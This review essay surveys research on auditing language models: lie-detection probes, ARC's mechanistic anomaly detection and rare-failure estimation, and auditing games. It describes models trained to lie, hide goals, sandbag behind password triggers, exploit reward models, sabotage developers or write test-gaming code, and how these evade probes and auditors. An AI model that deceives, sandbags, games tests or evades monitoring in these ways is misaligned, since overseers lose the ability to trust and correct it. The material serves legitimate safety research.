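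| Detector | What it reads | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probes failed for different reasons. Apollo's probe was also close to chance when a model was prompted, rather than trained, to hide the user's gender, so it did not suit this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 when the model was prompted, which suggests that training had made the lie harder for it to detect. On the trained models, a second AI that read their written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but partly because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the reasoning mentioned the secret.

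Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which remains plausible, is that detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many. The strong hope is that detectors could support claims such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% confidence. Cooney and colleagues consider this far out of reach. A probe's accuracy on a cooperative model does not carry over to a model under pressure to evade it.

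### What it takes for a model to believe something

Smith and colleagues objected in November 2025 that when a detector fails to flag a supposed lie, it may be right, because the model may not have been lying. To label an example as a lie, researchers need to know that the model believed the opposite of what it said, and they usually infer this from what it says elsewhere. But a model trained to give a wrong answer after a certain phrase might know that the answer is wrong, give it automatically, or have learned that the phrase changes which answer is right.

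Prompts cause similar confusion. In one widely used test, the model plays an agent guarding a secret facility who has to hide a breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions, snapping to attention before it assured the President that everything was secure. That reply would count as dishonest on the test, but Gemini may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues told it to stop role-playing in such tests, it almost always did. When Gemini was prompted to believe it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it was much harder to get it to drop the claim. Smith and colleagues think the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake.

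A model that is maintaining a lie will keep lying under questioning, so questioning reveals a model's real belief only if the model is honest. With a lying model, researchers have to guess its present belief from its answers in other situations, and the reliability of that inference was already in doubt.

One reply is to look only for plain lies, statements the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues see some merit in this. Researchers can produce plain lies much more easily than strategic deception. An auditor can also ask follow-up questions that force a model which has misled someone with a true statement to either admit it or lie. But a plain lie still requires a belief, so the doubts about reflexes, role-play and altered beliefs still apply.

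Cooney and colleagues' results support the objection. They examined seven existing families of model organisms and found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model that was meant to think the user was a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time in new situations. Their own gender models acted on the planted belief 60% to 78% of the time in such situations, which is better evidence but not proof. They also point out that showing a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only test detectors on lies they can already expose in some other way.

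### The largest test of the plain-lie approach

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, put the reply into practice at FAR.AI. Most of their training data avoids the question of belief because the transcript itself shows that the assistant's statement is false. For example, a tool reports that a file is missing, and the assistant then says it found the file. They collected 163,016 transcripts, some with such falsehoods and some without, and trained larger probes that read several layers and many tokens at once. They often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

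These probes were good at catching AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. On one set of scenarios they reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. But the agents had instructions to carry out the hidden task. On longer tasks, the probes also needed a question that mentioned a hidden side task, because vaguer questions caused too many false alarms.

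In harder cases, the transcript gave no clue that an answer was a falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked models a multiple-choice question ten times and kept it only if they gave the same answer every time. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and counted the model's answer as a falsehood if it followed the hint. The probes identified these falsehoods almost perfectly in all but the smaller models. The consistent answers are separate evidence of what the model believed, which meets part of Smith and colleagues' objection. The test still assumes that the hint changed the model's answer and not its belief.

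The test closest to an audit used eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Two models may give the same denial, one truthfully and the other falsely, so nobody could tell which was lying from the words alone. On five of the eight, the probes distinguished denials of a model's real goal from denials of goals it did not have, with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. The two gender models scored 0.81 and 0.83. This is a marked improvement on the earlier probes, but the researchers kept only the lies that were apparent from the models' written reasoning, and hid that reasoning from the probe.

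A much simpler method, which compared the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying that it had been untruthful, did about as well as the probe. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, and the probe's was 0.908. The models' output probabilities therefore still revealed much about whether they had been untruthful, and it is unclear how much the probe would add if those probabilities did not.

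The eighth result, for a model trained to do badly at mathematics, was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe worked, but that the model did not necessarily believe it had this goal when they asked. The score rose to 0.93 when they added an example of its deliberate underperformance to the conversation. Their explanation fits the evidence, but it also shows why the belief objection matters in practice. An auditor who gets a clean result from a model with an unknown flaw has no such example to add, and so cannot tell whether the model believed its denial or lied without the probe detecting it.

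One of the eight models had a goal that depended on the user. It steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and denied doing so, but behaved normally with users on a free plan. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a false-alarm rate of 2%. When free users asked about the same goal, it flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may, in a sense, believe it has no such goal. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would probably miss the goal, even with a probe that was almost perfect elsewhere.

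## Explaining networks well enough to predict rare failures, 2022 to 2026

Probes learn from examples, so they cannot be trained on a failure that has not happened yet. ARC's work since the ELK report is aimed at such failures. When its proposals for training an honest reporter ran into counterexamples, ARC began looking for ways to explain a network's behavior from its weights. The explanation would have to be detailed enough to calculate how often the network will misbehave on untried inputs.

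### Heuristic explanations

Proofs about the behaviour of large networks would be ideal but are rarely practical, so ARC instead wants *heuristic explanations*, which support an estimate without proving it. The default assumption is that the parts of a calculation are independent, and the explanation corrects the estimate by identifying where they are not.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example. A circuit receives three random bits and outputs 1 only if the first and second bits are both 1 and the second and third bits are both 1. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of both bits being 1, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But both pairs contain the second bit, and including that fact in the explanation raises the estimate to the correct 1/8.

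ARC assumes that a badly wrong estimate always has a cause of this kind, and calls this the no-coincidence principle. For example, if simulated billiard balls keep gathering at one end of a table when they should spread out evenly, something about the table or the collisions must explain it.

A program would use these explanations to calculate probabilities. People would not read them, because an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An auditor would therefore get probabilities rather than a description of what is wrong with the model. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, Christiano considers a chess program that deliberately plays badly in some positions. ARC's system would never report that the program had stopped trying, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning would fall in those positions, because the explanation has to cover why trying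 leads to wins.

### Two uses for an explanation

One use is *mechanistic anomaly detection*, flagging an output that looks right for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center introduced it in 2022 using the example of the diamond in the vault. Developers collect many cases in which they are sure nobody tampered with the cameras, and obtain an explanation of why the cameras show a diamond. In all these cases the explanation depends on the diamond being there. If someone later fakes the picture of a diamond, that explanation no longer accounts for the picture, and the system raises an alarm.

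This would solve the part of the auditing problem that ELK describes. But "a different reason" needs a precise meaning. Mark Xu said in an interview (Filan, 2023) that ARC hoped to get one from its mathematical work on heuristic arguments.

The other use, *low-probability estimation*, is for failures too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose auditors can run only 10,000 tests, and the model passes them all. Its true failure rate might be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a trillion. Over a billion uses, the higher rate would produce about 10,000 failures, and the lower one would probably produce none. These tests would not distinguish a model that waits for a rare opportunity to act against its developers from one that would never do so.

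ARC's main example shows how knowing a network's structure could help. It assumes a *catastrophe detector*, a program that judges whether an output is catastrophic. Suppose this detector fires only when three conditions hold together, each condition holds in one case in a million, and the three are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

If a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, observing it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, or more than 30,000 years at a million samples a second. Estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about a million samples per condition, or three seconds in total. Those estimates would be rough, since a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million samples. Estimating each probability to within about 10% would take 100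 million samples per condition, or five minutes in total.

Multiplying the three probabilities works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. An adversarial model might well act on conditions that tend to occur together, such as several signs that nobody is watching. The explanation therefore has to show that the conditions are independent, which is much harder than multiplying three numbers.

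Low-probability estimation also misses any catastrophe that the catastrophe detector fails to recognise. ARC hoped to catch these with anomaly detection. Let C be 1 if the detector judges an output catastrophic, and let A be 1 if the output passes the detector for an unusual reason. *Competing with sampling* proposes training the model to minimise the expected value of max(C, A), which penalises fooling the detector as much as causing an obvious catastrophe. This would give developers a way to respond to a bad result, which a detector alone does not.

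### The matching sampling principle

ARC had no standard for deciding whether its estimates were good enough until 2025, when it adopted sampling as the benchmark. The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for every type of network, some method can use the weights and a suitable explanation to estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling can with similar computation.

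In ARC's notation the network M has weights θ, the explanation is π, and the estimator is G. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. With a tolerance of ε, G may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times. The network receives a context c and a random input x, and the estimate must satisfy

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

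For ε = 0.01, the estimator is allowed the time of 10,000 runs and a typical error of 1% of the standard deviation of the output. Averaging 10,000 random samples gives the same error in the same time. ARC added the context because, without it, the explanation could consist of the right answer and the estimator could copy it out.

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*, a word that ARC cannot yet define formally. ARC's working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, of which there are 1,048,576. A simple analysis suggests an average output of 0, but 100 tested inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation of the outputs would count those 100 as 1, leave the rest at 0, and estimate the average as 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001.

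Such caution makes more sense for a model that may recognise tests than for an ordinary program, where it would be absurd. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by the researcher Michael Winer, published in June 2026, also applies the rule inside the network. If two neurons rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator must not rely on them always doing so.

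ARC thinks such a cautious method can keep up with sampling because any gap large enough for a sampler to detect should have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 in 49% of cases, when a simple analysis predicts 50%. A sampler needs about 10,000 samples to detect the difference. The cause might be that only ten of the bits affect the output, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. If the explanation identifies those ten bits, the estimator can check every combination and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work.

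### A result for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) met the benchmark for one kind of network, multilayer perceptrons with random weights. In these simple networks, every activation in one layer feeds into every activation in the next. The inputs are also random and follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The task is to estimate one particular network's average output over all inputs.

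Wu and colleagues do this without running any inputs through the network. They carry summary statistics called *cumulants* from layer to layer. First-order cumulants are the means of the activations, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants describe how far the activations depart from a Gaussian.

For example, a single neuron might multiply two inputs by 3 and 4 and add the results. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, so the sum has mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. The neuron then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the sum is Gaussian, with standard deviation 5, the average output after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 10,000 sampled inputs would typically be off by about 0.03.

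Later layers are harder because ReLU's output is no longer Gaussian, so the higher cumulants start to matter. A layer with 256 activations has 256 means, about 33,000 distinct variances and covariances, and about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants. The algorithm therefore stops at some maximum order and approximates the effect of ReLU with a polynomial.

If each layer has n activations, one run of the network takes about n² operations. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of about ε², so its total number of operations grows as n²/ε². The best version of the new method stores the higher cumulants in a compact form, and its number of operations grows as n/ε². At a width of 256, it could need 256 times fewer operations than sampling, though the formulas leave out constant factors. The proof covers very wide networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomials in place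 of ReLU, and it applies when the required squared error is about 1/n² or smaller.

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but most of the current software's running time goes to minor operations that barely affect the count.

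The test most relevant to auditing was to estimate how often an activation in the last hidden layer would exceed 3. With enough computation for about 5,700 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the event is rarer than 1 in 5,700. For events with a probability near 1 in 570,000, the new method had a relative error below 30%. It continued to beat every alternative Wu and colleagues tried until the probability fell to roughly 1 in 50 million.

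### From random networks to trained ones

A random network has learned nothing, so it has no knowledge to elicit and no hidden plan to find. Training selects weights for their combined effect, so the statistics that the method can ignore in a random network may be the important ones in a trained network. ARC does not expect the method to work even on a network with one hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. It has been developing another method for that case, in which the explanation includes extra information about the network.

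In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks that illustrates how far researchers are from explaining large models. One of the networks has 432 parameters and finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to estimate this network's performance mechanistically as well as sampling does. A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times larger. Later in 2026, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard.

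ARC argues for starting with random networks because trained ones contain the same randomness with learned structure on top. Researchers who cannot handle the randomness may be unable to tell whether they have understood the structure. Random networks are also still an unsolved problem. From May to September 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd ran a contest, with $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates of random networks' average activations. The warm-up used eight hidden layers, and ARC then raised the number to 32 because its own methods work poorly on deep networks.

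Real models also receive text from people instead of Gaussian noise, and no analysis of the weights can determine how often users ask for homework help or relationship advice. Winer would learn such facts by sampling and use mechanistic analysis only for the network, because training has shaped the network to look good to people and may have shaped it to fool them. He argues that nobody has optimised users' questions to fool people, unless someone has poisoned the data. The division is sensible, but Winer says ARC has spent very little time on the details.

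### Why ARC wants to watch training

Even a perfect method for analysing finished networks might fail against an adversary. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling a program without changing what it does, is possible. As Winer describes it, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power could learn more from the scrambled code than from running it. A neural network is also a program, so if someone obfuscated its weights this way, an auditor could record every activation and still learn no more than from black-box testing.

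In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the Alignment Research Center studied the related question of when a defender can detect the input that triggers a hidden behaviour. An attacker alters a program so that it misbehaves on one randomly chosen input, and the defender has to recognise that input when it arrives. An efficient defender can do this for some simple classes of program, such as decision trees, but assuming that obfuscation of this kind is possible, no efficient defender can do it for programs in general.

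These are worst-case arguments, and they give no reason to think that ordinary training produces obfuscated weights. But ARC wants methods that hold up in the worst case, so it plans to record structure as training adds it. In ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm follows the training run and builds the explanation alongside the model. This algorithm may take about as long as the training itself, which could double the cost of producing a model. *Competing with sampling* presents this as a small cost for avoiding a catastrophe.

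Recording also addresses the problem of a model learning facts that its overseers don't know. Suppose a model learns during training that certain chemicals would improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer. The explanation would incorporate this fact at the same time. If the model later proposed using the chemicals, the estimated chance of a catastrophe would reflect the danger even if no person knew about it.

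An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights could not use this method. The developer would have to build the explanation during training and hand it over, or keep a complete enough record for someone else to build it. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, warns that companies may keep building on a base model trained before ARC's method existed, and that they would then have to train a new one from scratch to use the method.

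### Matolcsi's objections and the replies

Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become sceptical of the plan. In 2025 he published three essays about the plan's obstacles, one on finding explanations and one on each of the two uses.

His main worry about explanations is that some facts about a network's behavior can't be explained by anything inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and ARC has to accept this as a brute fact about the data. But ARC might then also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, and so could miss deception. ARC had no rule for separating the two cases, and it didn't know how to divide a limited amount of computation among everything that might need explaining.

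Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now separates data from computation. It would accept simple facts about the inputs without explaining them, such as "Obama" following "Barack" in text, and explain everything the computation does with them. It would have to derive how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, because that follows from the rules and the two players' programs. A model's good behaviour is about as complicated as the model, so a preference for simple facts would rule out assuming it. This answer is much clearer than the one Matolcsi had while he was at ARC, but it enlarges the task because the explanation must now cover all the structure the model has learned.

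Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, objects that an unusual reason is not always a bad one. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI saves the diamond with a swarm of its own. Nothing like this happened in training, so the system would probably raise an alarm even though the diamond is safe. His former colleagues expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, but he thinks an unfamiliar drill might be enough to cause one. The system could also miss a betrayal, because a scheming model that behaved well in training to gain power later may betray its developers for the same reason, which would not register as unusual.

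ARC's proposed way to tell tampering from harmless novelty relies on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to look inconsistent. Suppose a plan steals the diamond and fakes two camera feeds. Without half of its steps, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If an honest plan is missing half of its steps, the thief may succeed, but the cameras will agree. Matolcsi considers this clever but gives a case where it fails. In this case, the thief tries to fake both feeds, and the AI honestly protects both cameras. Without half of the AI's steps, the thief fakes one feed, the pictures disagree, and the honest plan looks like tampering. ARC had no answer to this case.

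Simpler anomaly detectors have had mixed results. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested several on models trained to behave differently on cue. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous behaviour well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers think such detectors may be useful when little is at stake.

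Matolcsi's other essay, *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), questions the step of multiplying probabilities. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property occurs in 2 prompts out of 10,000. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, and the weights may not reveal which figure is closer. ARC replied that an estimate need only reflect what the model has learned about these correlations. Matolcsi spent a year trying to understand what that meant. He points out that if it means extracting the probability that a scheming model assigns to its own opportunity to act, the problem is ELK again.

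He also brings up the model that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048. Any distribution that people can write down gives those factors an astronomically small probability, so the danger would barely affect training. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that the method must handle distributions nobody can sample from, but does not show how.

Matolcsi's deepest doubt was whether low-probability estimation works at all. In early experiments on language models, ARC's method did worse than importance sampling, which tries inputs likely to cause the rare event and then corrects for having favoured them. Jacob Hilton of ARC noted in a talk, *Low probability estimation* (2025), that methods using the network's internals still beat naive sampling. The result of May 2026 is stronger evidence against Matolcsi's doubt, since the method had a large advantage on rare events without sampling. But the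 event in that result was a single activation exceeding 3, whereas Matolcsi had asked for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words, would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you".

### An undefined anomaly and two bets

Winer largely agrees with the critics about anomaly detection. He writes that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture", and that he cannot begin to say how it would work. Some of his colleagues remain optimistic, but ARC has mostly set the problem aside while it tries to explain why models perform well in training.

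Without anomaly detection, ARC's tools would share the weakness of the camera in the vault. Christiano suggests estimating the chance that an incident would look horribly wrong if people investigated it. He expects this estimate to jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless investigators would not notice the takeover. He thinks such estimates would still provide most of what ARC wants, and that the remaining cases will require philosophical work on what causes the things people observe.

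Christiano says the plan depends on two assumptions. He considers it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds to the second assumption, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. His evidence for the second is that, in the history of mathematics, people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have reliably explained them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and he hopes it can also find their explanations.

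He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about the models' behaviour that sampling cannot. Matolcsi puts the chance near zero. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a relative couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

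## Audits of models with planted secrets, 2025 and 2026

ARC's methods do not yet work on real language models, so auditors have to use tools that nobody can prove reliable, but they can measure how often the tools succeed. Since 2025, several groups have done this with auditing games like the one Hubinger proposed in 2021, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it.

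### A model that exploits its reward model

In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of people a model with a hidden objective related to how developers train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to answers with odd features, the chatbot can learn to produce those features even though no user wants them.

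In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt this model from the openly available Llama 3.3 70B, following the same three stages. They first trained it on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study, which found that reward models have 52 such preferences. For example, reward models score answers higher for including chocolate in recipes, needless decimal places or film recommendations. The researchers then rewarded the model for answers that fitted these preferences, and finally trained it to hide what it was doing. Hiding this was consistent with the fictional study, because one of the 52 preferences was against answers that blame a model's behaviour on flaws in its training.

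The model apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a list of habits. Sheshadri and colleagues left five of the preferences out of the second stage, so the model knew about them only from the documents, but it still exploited them. This general aim makes it a better stand-in for a misaligned model than one with a single bad habit.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The original model also revealed some of the secret when people got it to write something other than its own replies. When it wrote the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the preferences, and when it continued a text about an assistant, 11.4% did. Neither method worked on the replica after concealment training, and an AI interrogator got almost no confessions even when it knew the secret.

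A sparse autoencoder gave a better lead on the replica. One feature was active both where the model inserted a country's population or a film recommendation and on the documents about the fictional study. But in ordinary Llama the same feature responds mostly to technical text, including chemistry, so an auditor might easily have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the secret when they noticed the feature, and they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't know it. Researchers have since tried natural language autoencoders on the same planted objective.

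### Auditors that can play twice

A person can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill, so the results from four teams are weak evidence of how well a tool works. In July 2025, Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, introduced AI agents that could play the same game any number of times, each time from the same starting point.

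Bricken and colleagues' investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the March game in 13% of runs. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, but when they ran many copies in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to read through the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

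Interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to solving the March game. The search was unusually powerful there because the training data described the flaw. An agent that suspected something about reward models could search for the term and read about the fictional study. If a flaw arises by accident, the data may contain the examples that caused it, but it won't contain an explanation. The agent's results therefore don't show how well it would do on such a flaw, or without access to the data. Bricken and colleagues also developed the agent on the game they used to test it, so it may score lower on other games.

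### Secret words and other secrets

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, a small model, to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about one secret word, such as "smile", but never says the word or confirms a correct guess. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

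Besides sparse autoencoders, Cywiński and colleagues used the *logit lens*. A network normally turns only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens does this with an earlier layer's activations. While the "smile" model was giving hints, "smile" had a high probability in layers 30 to 37, although the model never wrote it.

| Method | Type | Share of models whose word it found in ten tries |
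|---|---|---|
| Ask for the word | Black-box | 0% |
| Ask with trick questions written by another AI | Black-box | 17.5% |
| Make the model's first reply start with "My secret word is" | Black-box | 15% |
| Do the same after three rounds of hints | Black-box | 70% |
| Let another model guess from the hints | Black-box | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per try | White-box | 35% |
| Logit lens, five guesses per try | White-box | 75% |
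| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per try | White-box | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per try | White-box | 55% |

The white-box tools did much better than direct questions but worse than the best black-box methods. With five guesses per try, a tool could produce up to 50 words in ten tries, so the 75% is generous. Cywiński and colleagues give little weight to the 95%, since a model hiding an objective would not give hints about it.

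A follow-up later that year, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* by Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), added two kinds of secret. Some models contain information about the user's gender but deny having it. Others follow an instruction written in Base64, a simple code, and refuse to reveal it. A smaller AI audited the models by trying to guess the secret. Starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is", or getting the model to write the user's side of the conversation, worked more than 90% of the time on both kinds. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less.

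One reason is that a model can refuse to answer without using the secret. When asked directly for the user's gender, the model can give its standard denial while its activations contain nothing about gender, and in that case recording every activation does not help. The white-box tools helped the auditor more on ordinary requests, where the model needed the secret to answer well.

In an earlier draft, white-box methods did unrealistically well on the Taboo models because the models had trained on little besides Taboo, which biased their activations towards the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues fixed this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data. They had trained the first set of Taboo models only on the game, so the white-box figures in the table may be too high for the same reason.

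### A game the auditors lost

In these games the auditors know there is a secret. In a real audit they also have to avoid flagging models that have no secret. AISI tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that deliberately do badly on tests so that evaluators will underestimate them. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A blue team had to tell which were which, and could use a weaker model it knew to be honest for comparison.

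The red team trained both sandbaggers to imitate that kind of weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. One of them, Cedar, learned to match the weaker model's probabilities for each token, so its mistakes looked genuine. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking tasks, and its password was tool descriptions indented by two spaces instead of four. The red team also gave some models suspicious but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. One honest model, Yew, was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model with a small model's scores.

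After 160 hours, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. Coin tosses would get two or three right on average. The team suspected all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

The blue team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Relying on its deception probes would have led to somewhat better answers, because they flagged a sandbagging model on many of the tests. But the probes also reacted to double negatives from an honest model. The team could not tell which alarms were real, so it largely ignored them.

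In a second phase, the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on a task, and this exposed Cedar. The team also cleared one honest model but became less sure about Oak, so it finished with a score of two out of five. It ran out of time to try the method on the hacking tasks, where training would probably have exposed Oak. However, training sometimes improved honest models too, which makes it less reliable for detecting sandbagging. For now, Taylor and colleagues recommend it as a way to *remove* possible sandbagging, which does not require knowing whether the model was sandbagging.

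The auditors did much better in a game at Anthropic in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and used two others as controls. Petri, an AI agent that red-teams models, produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. A person then spent up to two hours reviewing the results and classified all five models correctly.

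Petri's own reports would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, some of which contained open statements of intent, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations. The saboteurs had not learned to hide, so the result shows only that the audit can catch a model that sabotages its developer openly. Unlike AISI's blue team, the auditor did not face a red team that had prepared the models to mislead people.

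### AuditBench

With five models, one mistake changes the score by 20 percentage points. AuditBench has 56 models, each of which Sheshadri and colleagues made by giving Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model gives only positive feedback if the user is an Anthropic researcher, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third responds to impossible programming problems with code that only returns the answers needed to pass the tests.

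Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 documents describing tests in which a fictional model had shown it. Before any training to conceal the behaviour, models that learned from documents confessed in reply to about 51% of test prompts, and those that learned from conversations to about 9%, according to their summary of the work. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The weaker method only showed a model how to avoid confessing, while the stronger one also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

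The auditor is an AI agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model, and in most tests it gets one extra tool. At the end it writes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another AI judges that any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success across all 56 models |
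|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, assisted | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, assisted | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of replying in a chat. "Assisted" means another AI wrote up to 100 varied inputs, ran them and gave the agent the results. Without this help, none of the three black-box tools improved on plain chat.

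The assisted tools gained most on models that had learned from documents. There, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs against the weaker concealment training and 82.6% against the stronger. These models had learned their behaviour by predicting raw text, so continuing raw text is a good way to bring it out. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. The 58% therefore depends heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours, and nobody knows which method, if either, resembles how a real flaw would arise.

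The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, the five tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had learned from conversations, with the same concealment training, the rate stayed at about 34%. Against the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on document models and 3.8 points on conversation models.

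These averages hide some large differences. For one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent discovered the scepticism in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two assisted black-box tools.

No white-box tool helped with the model that praises Anthropic researchers. Assisted user messages revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model kept inventing Anthropic employees when it wrote as the user. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools all read activations from the same 50 general questions. A behaviour that depends on a particular kind of user may leave no trace in those activations, much as the gender models could deny their secret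 without using it.

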